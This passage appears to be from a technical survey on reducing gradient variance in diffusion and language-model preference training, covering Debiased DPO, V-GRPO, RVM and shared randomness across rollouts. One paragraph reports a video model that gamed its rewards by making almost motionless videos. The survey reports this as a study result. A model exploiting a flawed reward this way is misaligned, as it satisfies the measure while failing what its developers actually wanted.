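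Debiased DPO addresses bias in the preference labels. Human comparisons of images are expensive, so developers often have a model label most of the pairs. Pham and colleagues found that one such model, Qwen2.5-VL, tended to choose images that matched the prompt's meaning and style, and often gave too little weight to photorealism, which mattered more to people. Better estimates of the denoising errors would only make the diffusion model learn this bias more precisely.

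Let $L_i(q_i)$ be the loss on pair $i$ with the synthetic label and $L_i(z_i)$ the loss with a human one. If people have labelled a random $n_h$ of the $n$ pairs, Debiased DPO minimizes

$$\frac1n\sum_{\text{all pairs}}L_i(q_i)+\frac1{n_h}\sum_{\text{human-labelled}}\big[L_i(z_i)-L_i(q_i)\big].$$

The synthetic labels cancel on average, whatever their quality, as they do with the control variate in Robust RLHF. The method is equivalent to training each human-labelled pair on the target $q+\frac{n}{n_h}(z-q)$. Suppose people have labelled a quarter of the pairs, and the synthetic labeller gives an image a 70% chance of winning ($q=0.7$) when people choose it half the time. The target is 1.9 when a person chooses the image and −2.1 otherwise, which averages −0.1. The other three quarters of the pairs have a target of 0.7, so the overall average is 0.5, which matches how often people choose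 the image.

Removing the bias makes the labels noisier, and the target on human-labelled pairs has 16 times the variance of an ordinary human label. Pham and colleagues still report results approaching those of full human labelling with a quarter of the human labels. Their theory requires a labeller that was not trained on the same human labels, because otherwise $z-q$ shrinks toward zero and the correction disappears.

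### Each denoising step as an action

In online training, the model generates new images and a reward model scores them. Many current image and video generators use flow matching, which is closely related to diffusion. Flow matching defines the noisy copy of an image $y$ as $y_t=(1-t)y+t\varepsilon$ and trains a network $v_\theta$ to predict the velocity $\varepsilon-y$, the direction from the image to the noise. To generate an image, the model starts with noise and follows the velocity backwards in small steps. These steps are normally deterministic once the starting noise is fixed, so they don't provide the probabilities that a policy gradient needs.

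Flow-GRPO solves this by adding random noise to every step. Liu, He and Li (2026), in *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, describe how each step then becomes an action with a Gaussian probability. If $u$ is the change to the image over a step of length $h$, and $s_t$ sets the amount of added noise,

$$\log\pi_\theta(u\mid y_t,t,x) = -\frac{\|u-v_\theta h\|^2}{2s_t^2h}+\text{constant}.$$

Here $v_\theta$ points in the direction of generation. These probabilities are exact for the sampler the program uses. Flow-GRPO, which trains with them, raised accuracy from 63% to 95% on GenEval, a test of whether an image contains the right objects in the right arrangement.

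However, the gradient is noisy. Since $u-v_\theta h=s_t\sqrt h\,\xi$ for a standard Gaussian $\xi$, the derivative of the log-probability with respect to the velocity is $\sqrt h\,\xi/s_t$. This derivative points in the direction of the noise added at that step and is then multiplied by the final image's advantage. With 25 random steps, the advantage depends on all 25 noise samples, and most of it is unrelated to any one of them. Flow-GRPO also gives every step the same credit, although early steps set the layout of an image and late ones refine its details.

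Several successors reduce this noise by making fewer steps random. MixGRPO takes random steps only inside a window that slides along the schedule, and deterministic steps elsewhere. G²RPO makes only one step random, which ties differences in reward more closely to that step. TreeGRPO grows several images from the same partly finished one. These images share all their random draws up to the branching point, so comparing their rewards uses a form of common random numbers. Liu and colleagues report that TreeGRPO made training 2.4 times as fast without loss of alignment quality.

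### The ELBO as the likelihood

The alternative is to treat the whole image as one action and use an ELBO in place of its log-probability. To estimate the ELBO, the program adds fresh noise to a generated image and measures how well the network predicts the velocity. Training then doesn't depend on the sampling steps, so the program can generate images with a fast deterministic solver and doesn't need to store the intermediate steps.

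Training on the ELBO also gives the network a steadier target. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models via Velocity Matching*, Choi, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out that training on individual steps pulls the network toward whichever noisy intermediate image the sampler reached, whereas the ELBO pulls it toward the finished image that earned the reward.

The drawback of ELBO-based methods is that they must estimate the likelihood from a few random draws. DDPO (2023) and FPO (2025) reported that these methods did markedly worse on images than training on individual denoising steps. Wang, Mao and Yeung-Levy (2026) argue in *V-GRPO* that the variance of these estimates causes the gap and can be fixed.

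V-GRPO estimates the loss of image $y_i$ from $N$ pairs of time steps and noise, usually four, and uses the difference between the old and current models' losses to form the ratio in GRPO:

$$\hat L_\theta(y_i)=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^N \ell_\theta(y_i,t_j,\varepsilon_j), \qquad \rho_i=\exp\big(\hat L_{\mathrm{old}}(y_i)-\hat L_\theta(y_i)\big).$$

Like ESPO, V-GRPO uses the same draws for both models, so the ratio is exactly 1 until the model changes. Small errors in the ratio matter because V-GRPO's main experiment clips ratios that differ from 1 by more than about 0.006.

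Wang and colleagues found that a simple version of this method was unstable and that the loss differed greatly between time steps. Images with larger losses also tended to produce larger gradients, so an image could dominate an update because of its random draws rather than its reward. The researchers made three changes.

The first is to give all the images for one prompt the same time steps and noise. It is easy to see why this should help. Suppose the gradient of an image's loss has a part $h(t,\varepsilon)$ that depends only on the draws and a part that depends on the image. At the first update, the program weights each gradient by the image's advantage $A_i$. GRPO's advantages sum to zero within a group, so with shared draws the common part cancels:

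$$\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^G A_i\,h(t,\varepsilon)=0.$$

Separate draws would add variance of $\mathbb V[h]/(GN)$ for a group of $G$ images. Sharing the draws removes this variance without changing the expected gradient of this update or requiring extra network passes.

V-GRPO also stratifies the $N$ time steps, which likewise changes only how the draws depend on each other.

The remaining change, adaptive weighting, replaces the loss itself. The program converts the predicted velocity into a prediction of the clean image, squares the error, and divides by the average absolute error, which it treats as a constant when differentiating. If $e$ is the velocity error, the error in the clean image is $t e$, so the new loss is

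$$\frac{t\,\|e\|^2}{\text{average of }|e|}.$$

The division makes gradients closer in size, and the factor $t$ gives more weight to noisier copies. This may reduce variance, but it also changes the expected gradient.

Together, the three changes reduced the spread of the estimated losses within a group from 17% of their mean to 3.8%, a twentyfold drop in relative variance. But this drop concerns the value of the loss, which largely cancels in the ratio. More relevantly, loss size explained 33% of the variation in gradient length, down from 41%. Wang and colleagues did not measure how much the gradient itself varies around its mean.

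### What the speedups measure

The main experiments used the image models FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium (SD 3.5). The last column of the table averages several automatic rewards. Network evaluations are counted per image and include generation, estimation and training.

| Image model and method | Training steps | Network evaluations | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev, untrained | – | – | 1.25 |
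| FLUX.1-dev, MixGRPO | 300 | 29 | 1.41 |
| FLUX.1-dev, V-GRPO | 150 | 24 | 1.42 |
| FLUX.1-dev, V-GRPO | 300 | 24 | 1.45 |
| SD 3.5, untrained | – | – | 0.95 |
| SD 3.5, DiffusionNFT | 1,700 | 120 | 1.71 |
| SD 3.5, V-GRPO | 580 | 54 | 1.71 |

V-GRPO matched MixGRPO in half as many steps. It matched DiffusionNFT, which avoids likelihoods by contrasting a positive and a negative version of the model, in about a third as many. V-GRPO also used fewer evaluations per step, so the savings in computation were larger, with about 2.4 times fewer total evaluations than MixGRPO and 6.5 times fewer than DiffusionNFT.

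Some of this saving comes from sampling rather than variance reduction, because on FLUX.1-dev V-GRPO generated each image in 16 steps with a more accurate solver, while MixGRPO used 25 steps. The scores for competing methods come from those methods' own papers, and all four rewards in the FLUX.1-dev average were used in training. On SD 3.5, V-GRPO did better than DiffusionNFT on four of eight measures, worse on three and equally well on one.

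### Variance, weighting or smaller steps

V-GRPO also limits how far each update can move the model. Besides clipping ratios, it sometimes adds a KL penalty or replaces each advantage $A$ with $\eta\tanh(A/\eta)$, which leaves small values almost unchanged and caps large ones at $\eta$. Any of these could account for the stability that Wang and colleagues attribute to lower variance. Their ablations help to separate the causes:

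| Version | FLUX.1-dev | SD 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None of the three changes | Severely unstable | Severely unstable |
| Without shared draws | Unstable | Little effect |
| Without stratified time steps | Unstable | Little effect |
| Without adaptive weighting | Slightly lower reward | Little effect |

The results on FLUX.1-dev are strong evidence that high variance destabilizes training. Removing either coupling made training unstable, even with adaptive weighting and ratio clipping still in place. Training failed to converge with two draws per image, worked with four, and was only marginally better with eight. It seems that training works only once variance falls below some level, and that further reductions matter little.

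The weighting of time steps also matters, and a bad choice can undo the benefit of low variance. When Wang and colleagues kept the couplings but measured the error in the predicted noise instead of the clean image, training collapsed. Both versions use the same network outputs, but the change replaces the weighting factor $t$ with $1-t$, which favours nearly clean copies over noisy ones. Using the velocity error directly, without either factor, was stable but slightly slower.

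The training setup may explain the SD 3.5 results better than Wang and colleagues' conclusion that this model is inherently more robust to ELBO-based training. Each update used 48 prompts with 24 images each, or 1,152 images, compared with 96 on FLUX.1-dev. Averaging over 12 times as many images would reduce most of the noise by a similar factor, even without coupling. The SD 3.5 ablations also took only one gradient step per batch of images, so the ratio was always 1. A run with adaptive weighting but neither coupling would show whether weighting alone is enough in this setting.

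Step control solved more specific problems. On FLUX.1-dev, clipping the ratio prevented spikes in the loss, but a KL penalty alone did not. When SD 3.5 learned to render text in the last stage of training, its GenEval score fell from 0.92 to 0.87 with clipping but only to 0.91 with the KL penalty. Capping the advantages stabilized training with one gradient step per batch but did worse than ratio clipping when the reward was GenEval. These techniques limit the damage from a bad update, whatever caused it, and they change the expected gradient. They complement the couplings, but their effects cannot explain why removing a coupling made FLUX.1-dev unstable.

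### Advantage Weighted Matching

Advantage Weighted Matching (AWM) avoids the noisy ratio. It takes one gradient step on each fresh batch, so the old and current models are the same and the ratio is 1. The update is then ordinary velocity training with each image's loss multiplied by its advantage, plus a penalty for moving away from the reference model. V-GRPO used a similar update in two of its five training stages on SD 3.5, adding the couplings, adaptive weighting and capped advantages.

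Choi and colleagues prove that AWM has the same gradient as a special case of their own method, reward-based velocity matching (RVM), which minimizes

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb E\Big[r_i\,\big\|v_\theta-(\varepsilon-y_i)\big\|^2+\beta(r_i)\,\big\|v_\theta-v_{\mathrm{anchor}}\big\|^2\Big],$$

where $r_i$ is the reward weight and $v_{\mathrm{anchor}}$ is the velocity predicted by, for example, the frozen starting model. AWM corresponds to a constant $\beta$ and the reference model as anchor.

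In their comparison on rendering text with SD 3.5, AWM reached an accuracy of 0.80, against 0.92 for Flow-GRPO, 0.93 for DiffusionNFT and 0.95 for RVM. AWM also had the lowest scores on most measures of image quality. Since AWM and RVM share the same basic form, the gap between them must come from choices such as reward weights, anchors and training settings, so it is weak evidence against ELBO-based training. Wang and colleagues report an accuracy of 0.98 for V-GRPO on text rendering after only 25 gradient steps, but the setups differ and neither paper compares AWM with V-GRPO, so we can't tell whether V-GRPO's couplings would have closed the gap.

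Training on finished samples saves more compute for video, where generation requires a lot of it. On the 1.3-billion-parameter Wan2.1 video model, Choi and colleagues estimate that an iteration of RVM took 5.8 GPU-hours, compared with 13.5 for Flow-GRPO and 14.5 for DanceGRPO, another method that trains on individual steps.

RVM needed fewer computing resources, but it was still vulnerable to a bad reward. When Choi and colleagues used a standard set of video rewards for text alignment, visual quality and motion quality, the model learned to make almost motionless videos. Its movement score fell from 54 to 3 out of 100. Replacing the visual-quality reward with a human-preference one raised this score only to 6, even though the overall quality score improved by nine points. Adding a reward for measured movement raised the movement score to 75. As with Diffusion-DPO, a more precise gradient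 would have led to the same fault.

### Matched seeds for video prompts

Some video systems jointly train a language model that rewrites the user's request into a detailed prompt and a generator that turns the prompt into a video. A video may score well because the prompt was good or because the generator's random sampling happened to produce a good result. *FlowCred* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) separates these two causes with common random numbers.

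For each request, the language model writes four prompts, and the generator makes four videos from each using the same four seeds. A seed fixes both the starting noise and any random steps. Let $R_{k,m}$ be the reward for prompt $k$ with seed $m$. With $K$ prompts and $M$ seeds, the credit for a prompt is its average lead over the other prompts on the same seeds:

$$\hat A_k=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^M\Big(R_{k,m}-\frac1{K-1}\sum_{j\ne k}R_{j,m}\Big).$$

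The generator's credit for each video is $R_{k,m}$ minus the average of $R$ over the other seeds for the same prompt. The seeds must differ because the same prompt and seed would give the same video. V-GRPO also starts each image from different noise, and the images share only the noise it adds afterwards to estimate their likelihoods.

Zhu and colleagues measured 27% less variance in the prompt credit with matched seeds than with independent seeds. If all of the variance with independent seeds came from the seeds and every prompt had the same reward variance, this would imply a correlation of 0.27 between rewards for different prompts on the same seed. Matching seeds would then reduce variance as much as generating about 37% more videos, without the extra computation. The correlation is much lower than the 0.999 between LLaDA 1.5 and its reference model, as expected when different prompts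 turn the same starting noise into different scenes.

The effect on the finished system was small. On T2V-CompBench, which tests whether videos combine objects, attributes and actions correctly, matched seeds raised the score from 62.21 to 62.63. Scores from three training runs with matched seeds had a standard deviation of 0.32, so the 0.42 gain could partly be chance. The complete FlowCred system reached 64.46, but most of the further improvement came from a separate technique that coordinates the updates of the two models.

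## Sharing environment and grader randomness between rollouts

A language model that handles customer orders can fail because it chose the wrong action or because a tool happened to break. RLOO and GRPO compare several rollouts of the same prompt, so if each rollout meets different tool failures, the comparison rewards luck as well as good choices. A program that controls the simulator can remove some of this luck by giving every rollout in a group the same failures, a technique called common random numbers. *Luck Is Not Skill* (Sakib, 2026) is the most direct test of this idea in group-relative training. Its experiments use a simulated office where a program checks the agent's work, with no human preferences or learned reward model, so they bear on RLHF only indirectly.

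### Environmental luck and the rest

Let $\omega$ stand for all the randomness outside the model during an episode, such as tool failures and grader errors. Sakib calls this the schedule. For one prompt, the variance of the reward $R$ has two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(R) = \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_\omega\big(\mathbb{E}[R\mid\omega]\big)}_{\sigma^2_{\mathrm{env}}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\omega\big[\operatorname{Var}(R\mid\omega)\big]}_{\sigma^2_{\mathrm{pol}}}.$$

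The first part is environmental luck, the variance that arises because some schedules are easier than others. The second part is the remaining variance, which includes both differences in skill and cases where the same failure ruins one plan but not another. Environmental luck's share of the total variance is $\sigma^2_{\mathrm{env}}/\operatorname{Var}(R)$.

Two rollouts with separate schedules are independent, so the difference between their rewards has variance $2(\sigma^2_{\mathrm{env}}+\sigma^2_{\mathrm{pol}})$. If they share a schedule, their rewards have covariance $\sigma^2_{\mathrm{env}}$, and the variance of the difference falls to $2\sigma^2_{\mathrm{pol}}$. Suppose the agent succeeds 90% of the time on easy schedules and 30% of the time on hard ones, and the two kinds are equally common. Then $\sigma^2_{\mathrm{env}} = 0.09$ and $\sigma^2_{\mathrm{pol}} = 0.15$, so the schedule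 accounts for 37.5% of the reward variance. Sharing it lowers the variance of the difference from 0.48 to 0.30.

Sharing also leaves the expected gradient unchanged if each rollout's baseline is the mean reward of the other rollouts. Sharing correlates those rewards with the rollout's own reward, but for a fixed schedule they are still independent of the words the model samples in that rollout, and the proof requires only this independence.

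### When sharing makes the gradient noisier

Giving each of eight rollouts its own schedule averages the gradient over eight environments. If the rollouts share one schedule, an unusual schedule affects the whole group's gradient instead of about an eighth of it. Sharing removes noise from the comparison between rollouts, but it can add more noise to the gradient than it removes.

For one kind of noise, Sakib derives exactly when sharing helps. Suppose a grader fails each correct answer with probability $q$ and never passes a wrong one. Let $r_i$ be 1 if rollout $i$ is truly correct and 0 otherwise, let $S_i$ be its score $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$, and let $\bar S$ be the average score in the group. With a perfect grader and the group mean as baseline, the gradient estimate is

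$$g_c = \frac1G\sum_i r_i\,(S_i-\bar S).$$

If the grader's errors are separate, each correct rollout's term drops out of this sum independently with probability $q$, so the variances of the terms add up. If the errors are shared, all the terms drop out together, and the estimate is either $g_c$ or zero. For a given set of rollouts, the grader therefore adds a variance of

$$\frac{q(1-q)}{G^2}\sum_i r_i\,\|S_i-\bar S\|^2 \ \text{ (separate)} \qquad\text{or}\qquad q(1-q)\,\|g_c\|^2 \ \text{ (shared)}.$$

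The mean is $(1-q)\,g_c$ in both cases, so the rest of the variance is the same. Sharing lowers the gradient variance if and only if

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|g_c\|^2 < \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i \frac{r_i}{G^2}\,\|S_i-\bar S\|^2\Big].$$

The left side is the squared length of a sum, and the right side is the sum of the squared lengths of its terms. Sharing helps when the terms point in different directions and hurts when they reinforce each other.

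The one-parameter model that answers correctly half the time shows the harmful case. Its score is $\tfrac12$ for a correct answer and $-\tfrac12$ for a wrong one, so the terms for all correct answers point the same way. With eight rollouts and a grader that fails 10% of correct answers, the variances are:

| Variance | Separate errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between two rewards | 0.495 | 0.450 |
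| Gradient, due to the model's sampling | 0.00138 | 0.00138 |
| Gradient, due to grader errors | 0.00123 | 0.00446 |
| Gradient, total | 0.00261 | 0.00584 |

Sharing randomness between rollouts lowers the variance of reward differences by 9% but more than doubles the variance of the gradient. With a perfect grader, the gradient estimate hardly varies from group to group. Wrongly failing one answer out of eight changes the estimate only a little, but an error shared by the whole group reduces it to zero.

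A language model has millions or billions of parameters, so the scores of different responses may be nearly orthogonal. If the scores were exactly orthogonal and had equal norms, sharing would lower the variance for every group with at least two correct rollouts and leave it unchanged for the others.

Sharing grader errors is always better when every rollout in a group is correct. The true rewards are then equal, but with $q=0.1$ and separate errors, the grader assigns unequal rewards in 57% of such groups of eight. If it fails one of the eight, GRPO's normalization gives that correct rollout an advantage of −2.47 and each of the others +0.35. A shared error fails all eight, so every advantage is zero.

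*Look Back* (Kim, Abbasov and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general condition for rollouts that branch from the same state and share the environment's later randomness. It distinguishes common luck, which changes the reward of every action equally and so cancels in a group comparison, from luck that interacts with the action and doesn't cancel. The paper proves that sharing lowers the gradient variance of RLOO if the standard deviation of the common luck is at least $1+\sqrt{G+4}$ times that of the interaction, or about 4.5 times for a group of eight. In the one-parameter example, both standard deviations are 0.15, because a grader error removes the reward from a correct answer but doesn't change the reward of a wrong one.

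### A registered experiment

Sakib trained the model Qwen3.5-2B to handle customer requests in a simulated back office. The model had 13 tools for tasks such as looking up orders, issuing refunds and scheduling shipments. A program compared the final records with the correct ones, field by field.

Some runs had tool faults. Each eligible call had a 25% chance of a problem such as a temporary error, an outage or outdated data, and about three quarters of episodes had at least one. Event-keyed draws tied each fault to a particular tool and record, regardless of call order. In other runs the tools worked, but the grader marked 10% of correct results as failures. For each kind of noise, three runs shared noise schedules between rollouts and three used separate ones. Every run had 100 training steps with eight rollouts for each of 24 prompts. Two more runs without noise served as a reference.

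The main measure was the area under the learning curve, which is the average true success rate over evaluations during training. To pass, sharing had to raise this area for every seed and by at least 0.03 on average, without a contrary result in final success. Sakib registered these criteria on 8 September 2026, after seeing the results of one pilot run but before the other 13 runs.

| Noise and measure | Shared | Separate | Difference for each seed |
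|---|---|---|---|
| Tool faults, area under the curve | 0.629 | 0.592 | +0.054, −0.002, +0.059 |
| Tool faults, final success (%) | 66.8 | 61.8 | +4.0, +1.0, +10.2 |
| Grader errors, area under the curve | 0.864 | 0.862 | +0.001, +0.020, −0.013 |
| Grader errors, final success (%) | 89.4 | 88.0 | +0.3, +2.7, +1.2 |

Sharing missed the criterion under both kinds of noise. Under tool faults, the average gain of 0.037 was large enough, but one seed showed a tiny loss, and the 95% interval ran from −0.004 to 0.078. Final success under faults was higher with sharing for all three seeds, which is encouraging, but some of the gains are small, and Sakib had already seen results on the test tasks during earlier work. On a secondary test of recovery, in which the first attempt at every change to the records failed, sharing was ahead by 5.4 points. This gain met the test's registered criterion, though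 the interval again included zero.

Under grader errors, the average difference in area was only 0.003, with an interval from −0.029 to 0.033. The two runs without noise averaged 0.878, just 0.016 above the runs with separate grader errors, so even a perfect grader might not have produced the required 0.03 improvement. When Sakib repeated one of the shared runs on another type of accelerator with the same seed and data, the area was 0.902 instead of 0.852, a larger difference than the required 0.03.

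### Measured gradient variance

The evidence on gradient variance is more consistent. Sakib took eight saved versions of the model from two runs with shared tool faults and computed gradients over all 33.6 million trainable parameters. Sharing lowered the variance for every version:

| | Grader errors | Tool faults |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in gradient variance | 21–30% | 40–63% |

For grader errors, the left side of the exact condition was only 19–27% of the right side, so these models were far from the one-parameter counterexample. Under tool faults, the gradient variance fell by more than the variance of reward differences. In one run, the gradient variance fell by 40% and the variance of reward differences by 34% when measured at the start of training, and by 63% and 55% when measured at the end.

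These figures are for advantages computed without GRPO's division by the standard deviation. With that division, and with the weights that correct for differences between the generation and training software, sharing lowered the variance in 15 of 16 measurements and raised it by 4% in the other.

The measurements have no uncertainty intervals, and the ones for tool faults come from regrouping the same limited set of rollouts many times. None of the saved models had been trained with grader errors. The average gradient should in theory be the same with and without sharing, but at the end of one run the measured average was about half as long with sharing. Sampling noise makes the average of a noisier estimate longer, which could explain much of the gap, but Sakib does not assume it explains all of it.

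Lower gradient variance did not reliably lead to faster learning. Six of the eight versions, counting the starting model, come from the second seed's run with shared faults. Sharing lowered the gradient variance throughout that run, but its learning curve was no better than that of the matching run with separate faults.

Lower variance may not be the only cause of the gains under tool faults. Training divided advantages by the group's standard deviation, which makes the expected update depend on whether rollouts in a group share a schedule. In the earlier example, a large group with separate schedules has a success rate of 60%, so the division multiplies the gradients from both easy and hard schedules by about 2.0. With shared schedules, each group has its own success rate, and the factor is 3.3 for easy schedules and 2.2 for hard ones. Sharing therefore changed what the runs optimized. Sakib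 registered a comparison without the division, which would separate the two effects, but did not run it.

Two other studies found that sharing improved the trained model. Kim and colleagues trained agents to play Chrome's dinosaur game, in which the player jumps over or ducks under randomly generated obstacles. Over 15 runs with each method, agents hit 3.3% of obstacles when rollouts shared the same obstacles and 7.3% when they did not. The standard deviation was 0.4 points with sharing and 14 points without, so the benefit probably came largely from avoiding a few failed runs.

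Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained language models on Python problems and inverted the test results 10% of the time, either for a whole group at once or separately for each rollout. The best validation scores were:

| Model | No errors | Shared errors | Separate errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.900 | 0.891 | 0.864 |
| GLM4 9B | 0.905 | 0.900 | 0.866 |

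These errors cause wrong programs to pass and correct ones to fail, so a shared error reverses the group's gradient instead of removing it. Shared errors still did better than separate ones, perhaps because they create no false contrasts between programs in a group that is all correct or all wrong. The results for separate errors come from only two runs with Qwen and one with GLM.

### Empty comparisons and fewer environments

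Groups whose rollouts all earn the same reward add nothing to the gradient. Under tool faults, they made up 52–54% of groups when rollouts shared a schedule and about 13% when each rollout had its own. *Selective Rollout* (Zhai and Wang, 2026) gives about 40% as the usual figure for training agents. Sharing a schedule makes these groups more common because an easy schedule lets all the rollouts succeed and a hard one can make them all fail. In the earlier example, the chance that all eight rollouts succeed is 43% on a shared easy schedule and 2% on separate schedules.

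The measured reductions in gradient variance already include the effect of these empty groups. The groups still waste computation, because the model generates eight long episodes for each one that contribute nothing to the gradient. Replacing empty groups with new ones would favour schedules with mixed outcomes and so change the expected gradient.

When the grader made errors, 57–62% of groups with shared errors had no contrast, compared with 22–25% of groups with separate errors. The figure was 56–59% in the runs without noise, so sharing the errors lost very little contrast. Most of the additional contrasts in the runs with separate errors were therefore probably false.

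The other drawback of shared schedules is that training covers fewer different environments, 24 instead of 192 per step and 2,400 instead of 19,200 per run. A model might then learn less about rare faults. Sakib tested this on two types of fault that never appeared in training, and the models trained with shared schedules did 2.3 points better on average. The 90% interval ran from −0.4 to 5.2 points, which makes a large loss unlikely for these two types but doesn't rule one out for others.

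The benefit depends on how much luck there is to remove. In the first version of the office, the luck share was 0.03. After Sakib corrected several faults in the design and adjusted the mixture of failures, the share rose to 0.33–0.38 at the start of training. Large luck shares also occur elsewhere. In *Branch-and-Commit for Frozen RL Agents* (2026), an already trained agent tried several continuations of the game Craftax from the same point, and sharing the game's random draws between them removed about 69% of the spread in outcomes. The office results come from one small model in one simulated environment, trained for 100 steps with three seeds. Sakib does not treat the luck share as a predictor of learning gains.

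### Reward models, judges and human answers

In ordinary RLHF, a fixed reward model gives the same response the same score every time. Its errors can be large, but there are no random draws to share. The same is true of many programs that check answers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that rule-based checkers for mathematics fail about 7–14% of correct answers and rarely pass wrong ones, an error pattern similar to that of the grader in the office experiment. However, these checkers usually fail an answer because of its format or notation, so checking it again would give the same result. A model can learn to avoid such errors by writing its answers differently, but it cannot avoid random errors this way.

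A language model used as a judge has its own randomness. In *OSReward* (2026), running the same judge twice on the same input changed 6–9% of its verdicts. A program could use the same random seed to judge every response in a group, but because the responses differ, the same random numbers might shift the verdicts in different directions.

Much of a judge's inconsistency also comes from the wording of the response rather than from sampling, and sharing a seed would not reduce that part. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, reworded each of 60 travel plans in 55 ways without changing the content. One judge, Gemini-3-Flash, gave identical scores on exact repeats of a text, but its scores varied across the rewordings. For medium- and high-quality plans that had to suit eight people, the variance across rewordings was 2.6 times the variance across exact repeats,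 averaged over three judges.

Comparing all the responses in a single call gives them the same judge, instructions and standard. Jia, Zhang and Jiang (2026), in *Prioritizing the Best*, used this approach to train a model that reasons about images, with a judge that ranked the correct responses to each question. The model's answers were both correct and consistent with its reasoning 54.7% of the time, compared with 52.3% when the judge scored each response separately. The method also replaced scores with ranks, so shared randomness may not explain the improvement.

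Sharing a random draw between rollouts works best when the draw makes a judge more lenient or more severe towards every response, and does little when it changes which response the judge prefers, as it often does when people disagree. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies models that recommend films, books and music to people asking on Reddit. The standard method picks one person who replied to the request and rewards all eight of the model's lists for the titles that person named, so the lists already share the draw. Even so, in the film data, the choice of person accounted for 85% of the variance in the advantages, and in 55% of comparisons all eight lists received the same score.

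Averaging over people worked better than sharing one person between rollouts. The researchers computed the advantages separately for everyone who had replied, then averaged them. This left the expected update unchanged, and a 2-billion-parameter model recalled 0.93 percentage points more of the titles that people had suggested. The method is Rao-Blackwellization applied to the choice of person. It took little extra computation because the replies already existed and a list can be checked against them quickly. With a language model as the judge, averaging over several opinions would take an additional call for each one.

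## Whether lower variance changes what a model learns

Reducing gradient variance could affect training in three ways. Training may reach the same model sooner, which saves computation without changing the model's preferences. It may reach a different solution of the same objective, such as a different but equally good style of answer. Or the method that reduced the variance may also have changed the objective. A better benchmark score could result from any of the three.

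### Telling the claims apart

To test whether two methods optimize the same objective, one can freeze a model partway through training and compute its gradient many times with each method. If the average gradients differ by more than sampling error, the objectives are different. Noise inside the DPO loss causes such a difference because it biases the gradient. KL estimators whose gradient is that of a different penalty also cause one.

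If the averages agree, the next step is to train the noisier run for longer, with a learning rate tuned for it.

| Claim | Average gradients of a frozen model | After longer training of the noisier run |
|---|---|---|
| Same model sooner | Equal | The models agree on every kind of preference |
| Different solution | Equal | The models still differ, over many seeds |
| Changed objective | Different | The models usually still differ |

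Models trained with different amounts of gradient noise should be compared at the same distance from the reference model. Random errors in the steps add up to a random walk, so a noisier run can drift further from the reference without having learned more.

### Batch size and speed

The best evidence that lower variance produces the same model sooner comes from experiments on batch size. In *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics with GRPO, using 64 to 4,096 prompts per batch and eight responses to each. They raised the learning rate in proportion to the square root of the batch size. Between 64 and 1,024 prompts, accuracy on two AIME competitions followed nearly the same curve when plotted against the number of training responses. Batches of 2,048 and 4,096 prompts departed from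 that curve. When they doubled the batch from 128 to 256 prompts without raising the learning rate, the model needed 67% more responses to reach the same accuracy.

The higher learning rate restores the noise that larger batches remove, so this result doesn't show that a less noisy run learns the same thing. The typical gradient length fell almost as fast as one over the square root of the batch size, which suggests that most of each gradient was noise. Adam, the optimizer in these runs, divides each parameter's gradient by its typical recent size. When gradients are mostly noise, dividing by this smaller size and multiplying by a higher learning rate leaves both the average progress and the random drift per response unchanged. Li and colleagues also note that runs with matching scores may have learned different policies.

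*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) reports that runs with larger batches learned more slowly at first but settled at a higher level of performance. Runs with smaller batches stopped improving early on downstream benchmarks, even while their scores on problems like the training ones kept rising. That looks more like a difference in what the models learned than in how fast they learned it. But a noisy run at a fixed learning rate also keeps fluctuating around its optimum, which can lower its final score without changing the preferences the model learns.

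### The argument for a different solution

The argument that noise changes the solution starts from the claim that some kinds of preference have noisier gradients than others. If the optimizer responds to noise nonlinearly, the model would learn a noisier preference at a different speed from a less noisy one, even if their average gradients were equal. This difference in speed would affect the final model's mix of preferences if training stops early or the objective has many solutions.

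Gradient noise probably differs between preferences. Label noise is largest relative to the signal where annotators are nearly evenly split. Rare preferences are also noisy, because most batches contain few examples of them. Suppose one preference contributes a gradient of 1 on every pair, while another contributes 100 on one pair in 100 and 0 on the rest. Both have a mean of 1, but their variances are 0 and 99.

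A minority's preferences are rare in this sense only if they concern separate pairs, such as responses to questions about a particular religion. If 10% of annotators disagree with the rest about the same pairs, their votes are part of the label noise on those pairs. DPO then trains the model toward a 90% preference for the majority's choice, and estimating the gradient more precisely doesn't change that target.

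### Adam's response to noise

Adam keeps a running average $m$ of each parameter's gradient and another, $v$, of its square. It moves the parameter by the learning rate times $m/\sqrt v$, a ratio that *Adam* (2014), the paper that introduced the method, calls a signal-to-noise ratio. If the gradient has mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and both running averages are close to their expected values, the step is proportional to

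$$\frac{\mu}{\sqrt{\mu^2+\sigma^2}} = \frac{\operatorname{sign}(\mu)}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2/\mu^2}}.$$

*Dissecting Adam* (Balles and Hennig, 2017) uses the form on the right to separate the direction of the step from the damping caused by noise. For the two preferences with variances of 0 and 99, the formula gives rates of 1 and 0.1, so after the same number of steps the model would have moved ten times as far on the common preference as on the rare one. This result is derived from an idealized step, and no experiment cited here confirms it for preference training.

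The next table applies the formula to larger batches, which divide the variance by the batch size. It also includes two preferences that affect every pair at the first step of DPO, where a vote determines only the sign of the gradient. The rate for these preferences with one vote is $2p-1$, where $p$ is the probability that an annotator picks the better response.

| Pairs per batch | Reward gap of 3 ($p=0.95$) | Reward gap of 1 ($p=0.73$) | Rare preference (1 pair in 100) |
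|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.46 | 0.10 |
| 16 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| No noise | 1 | 1 | 1 |

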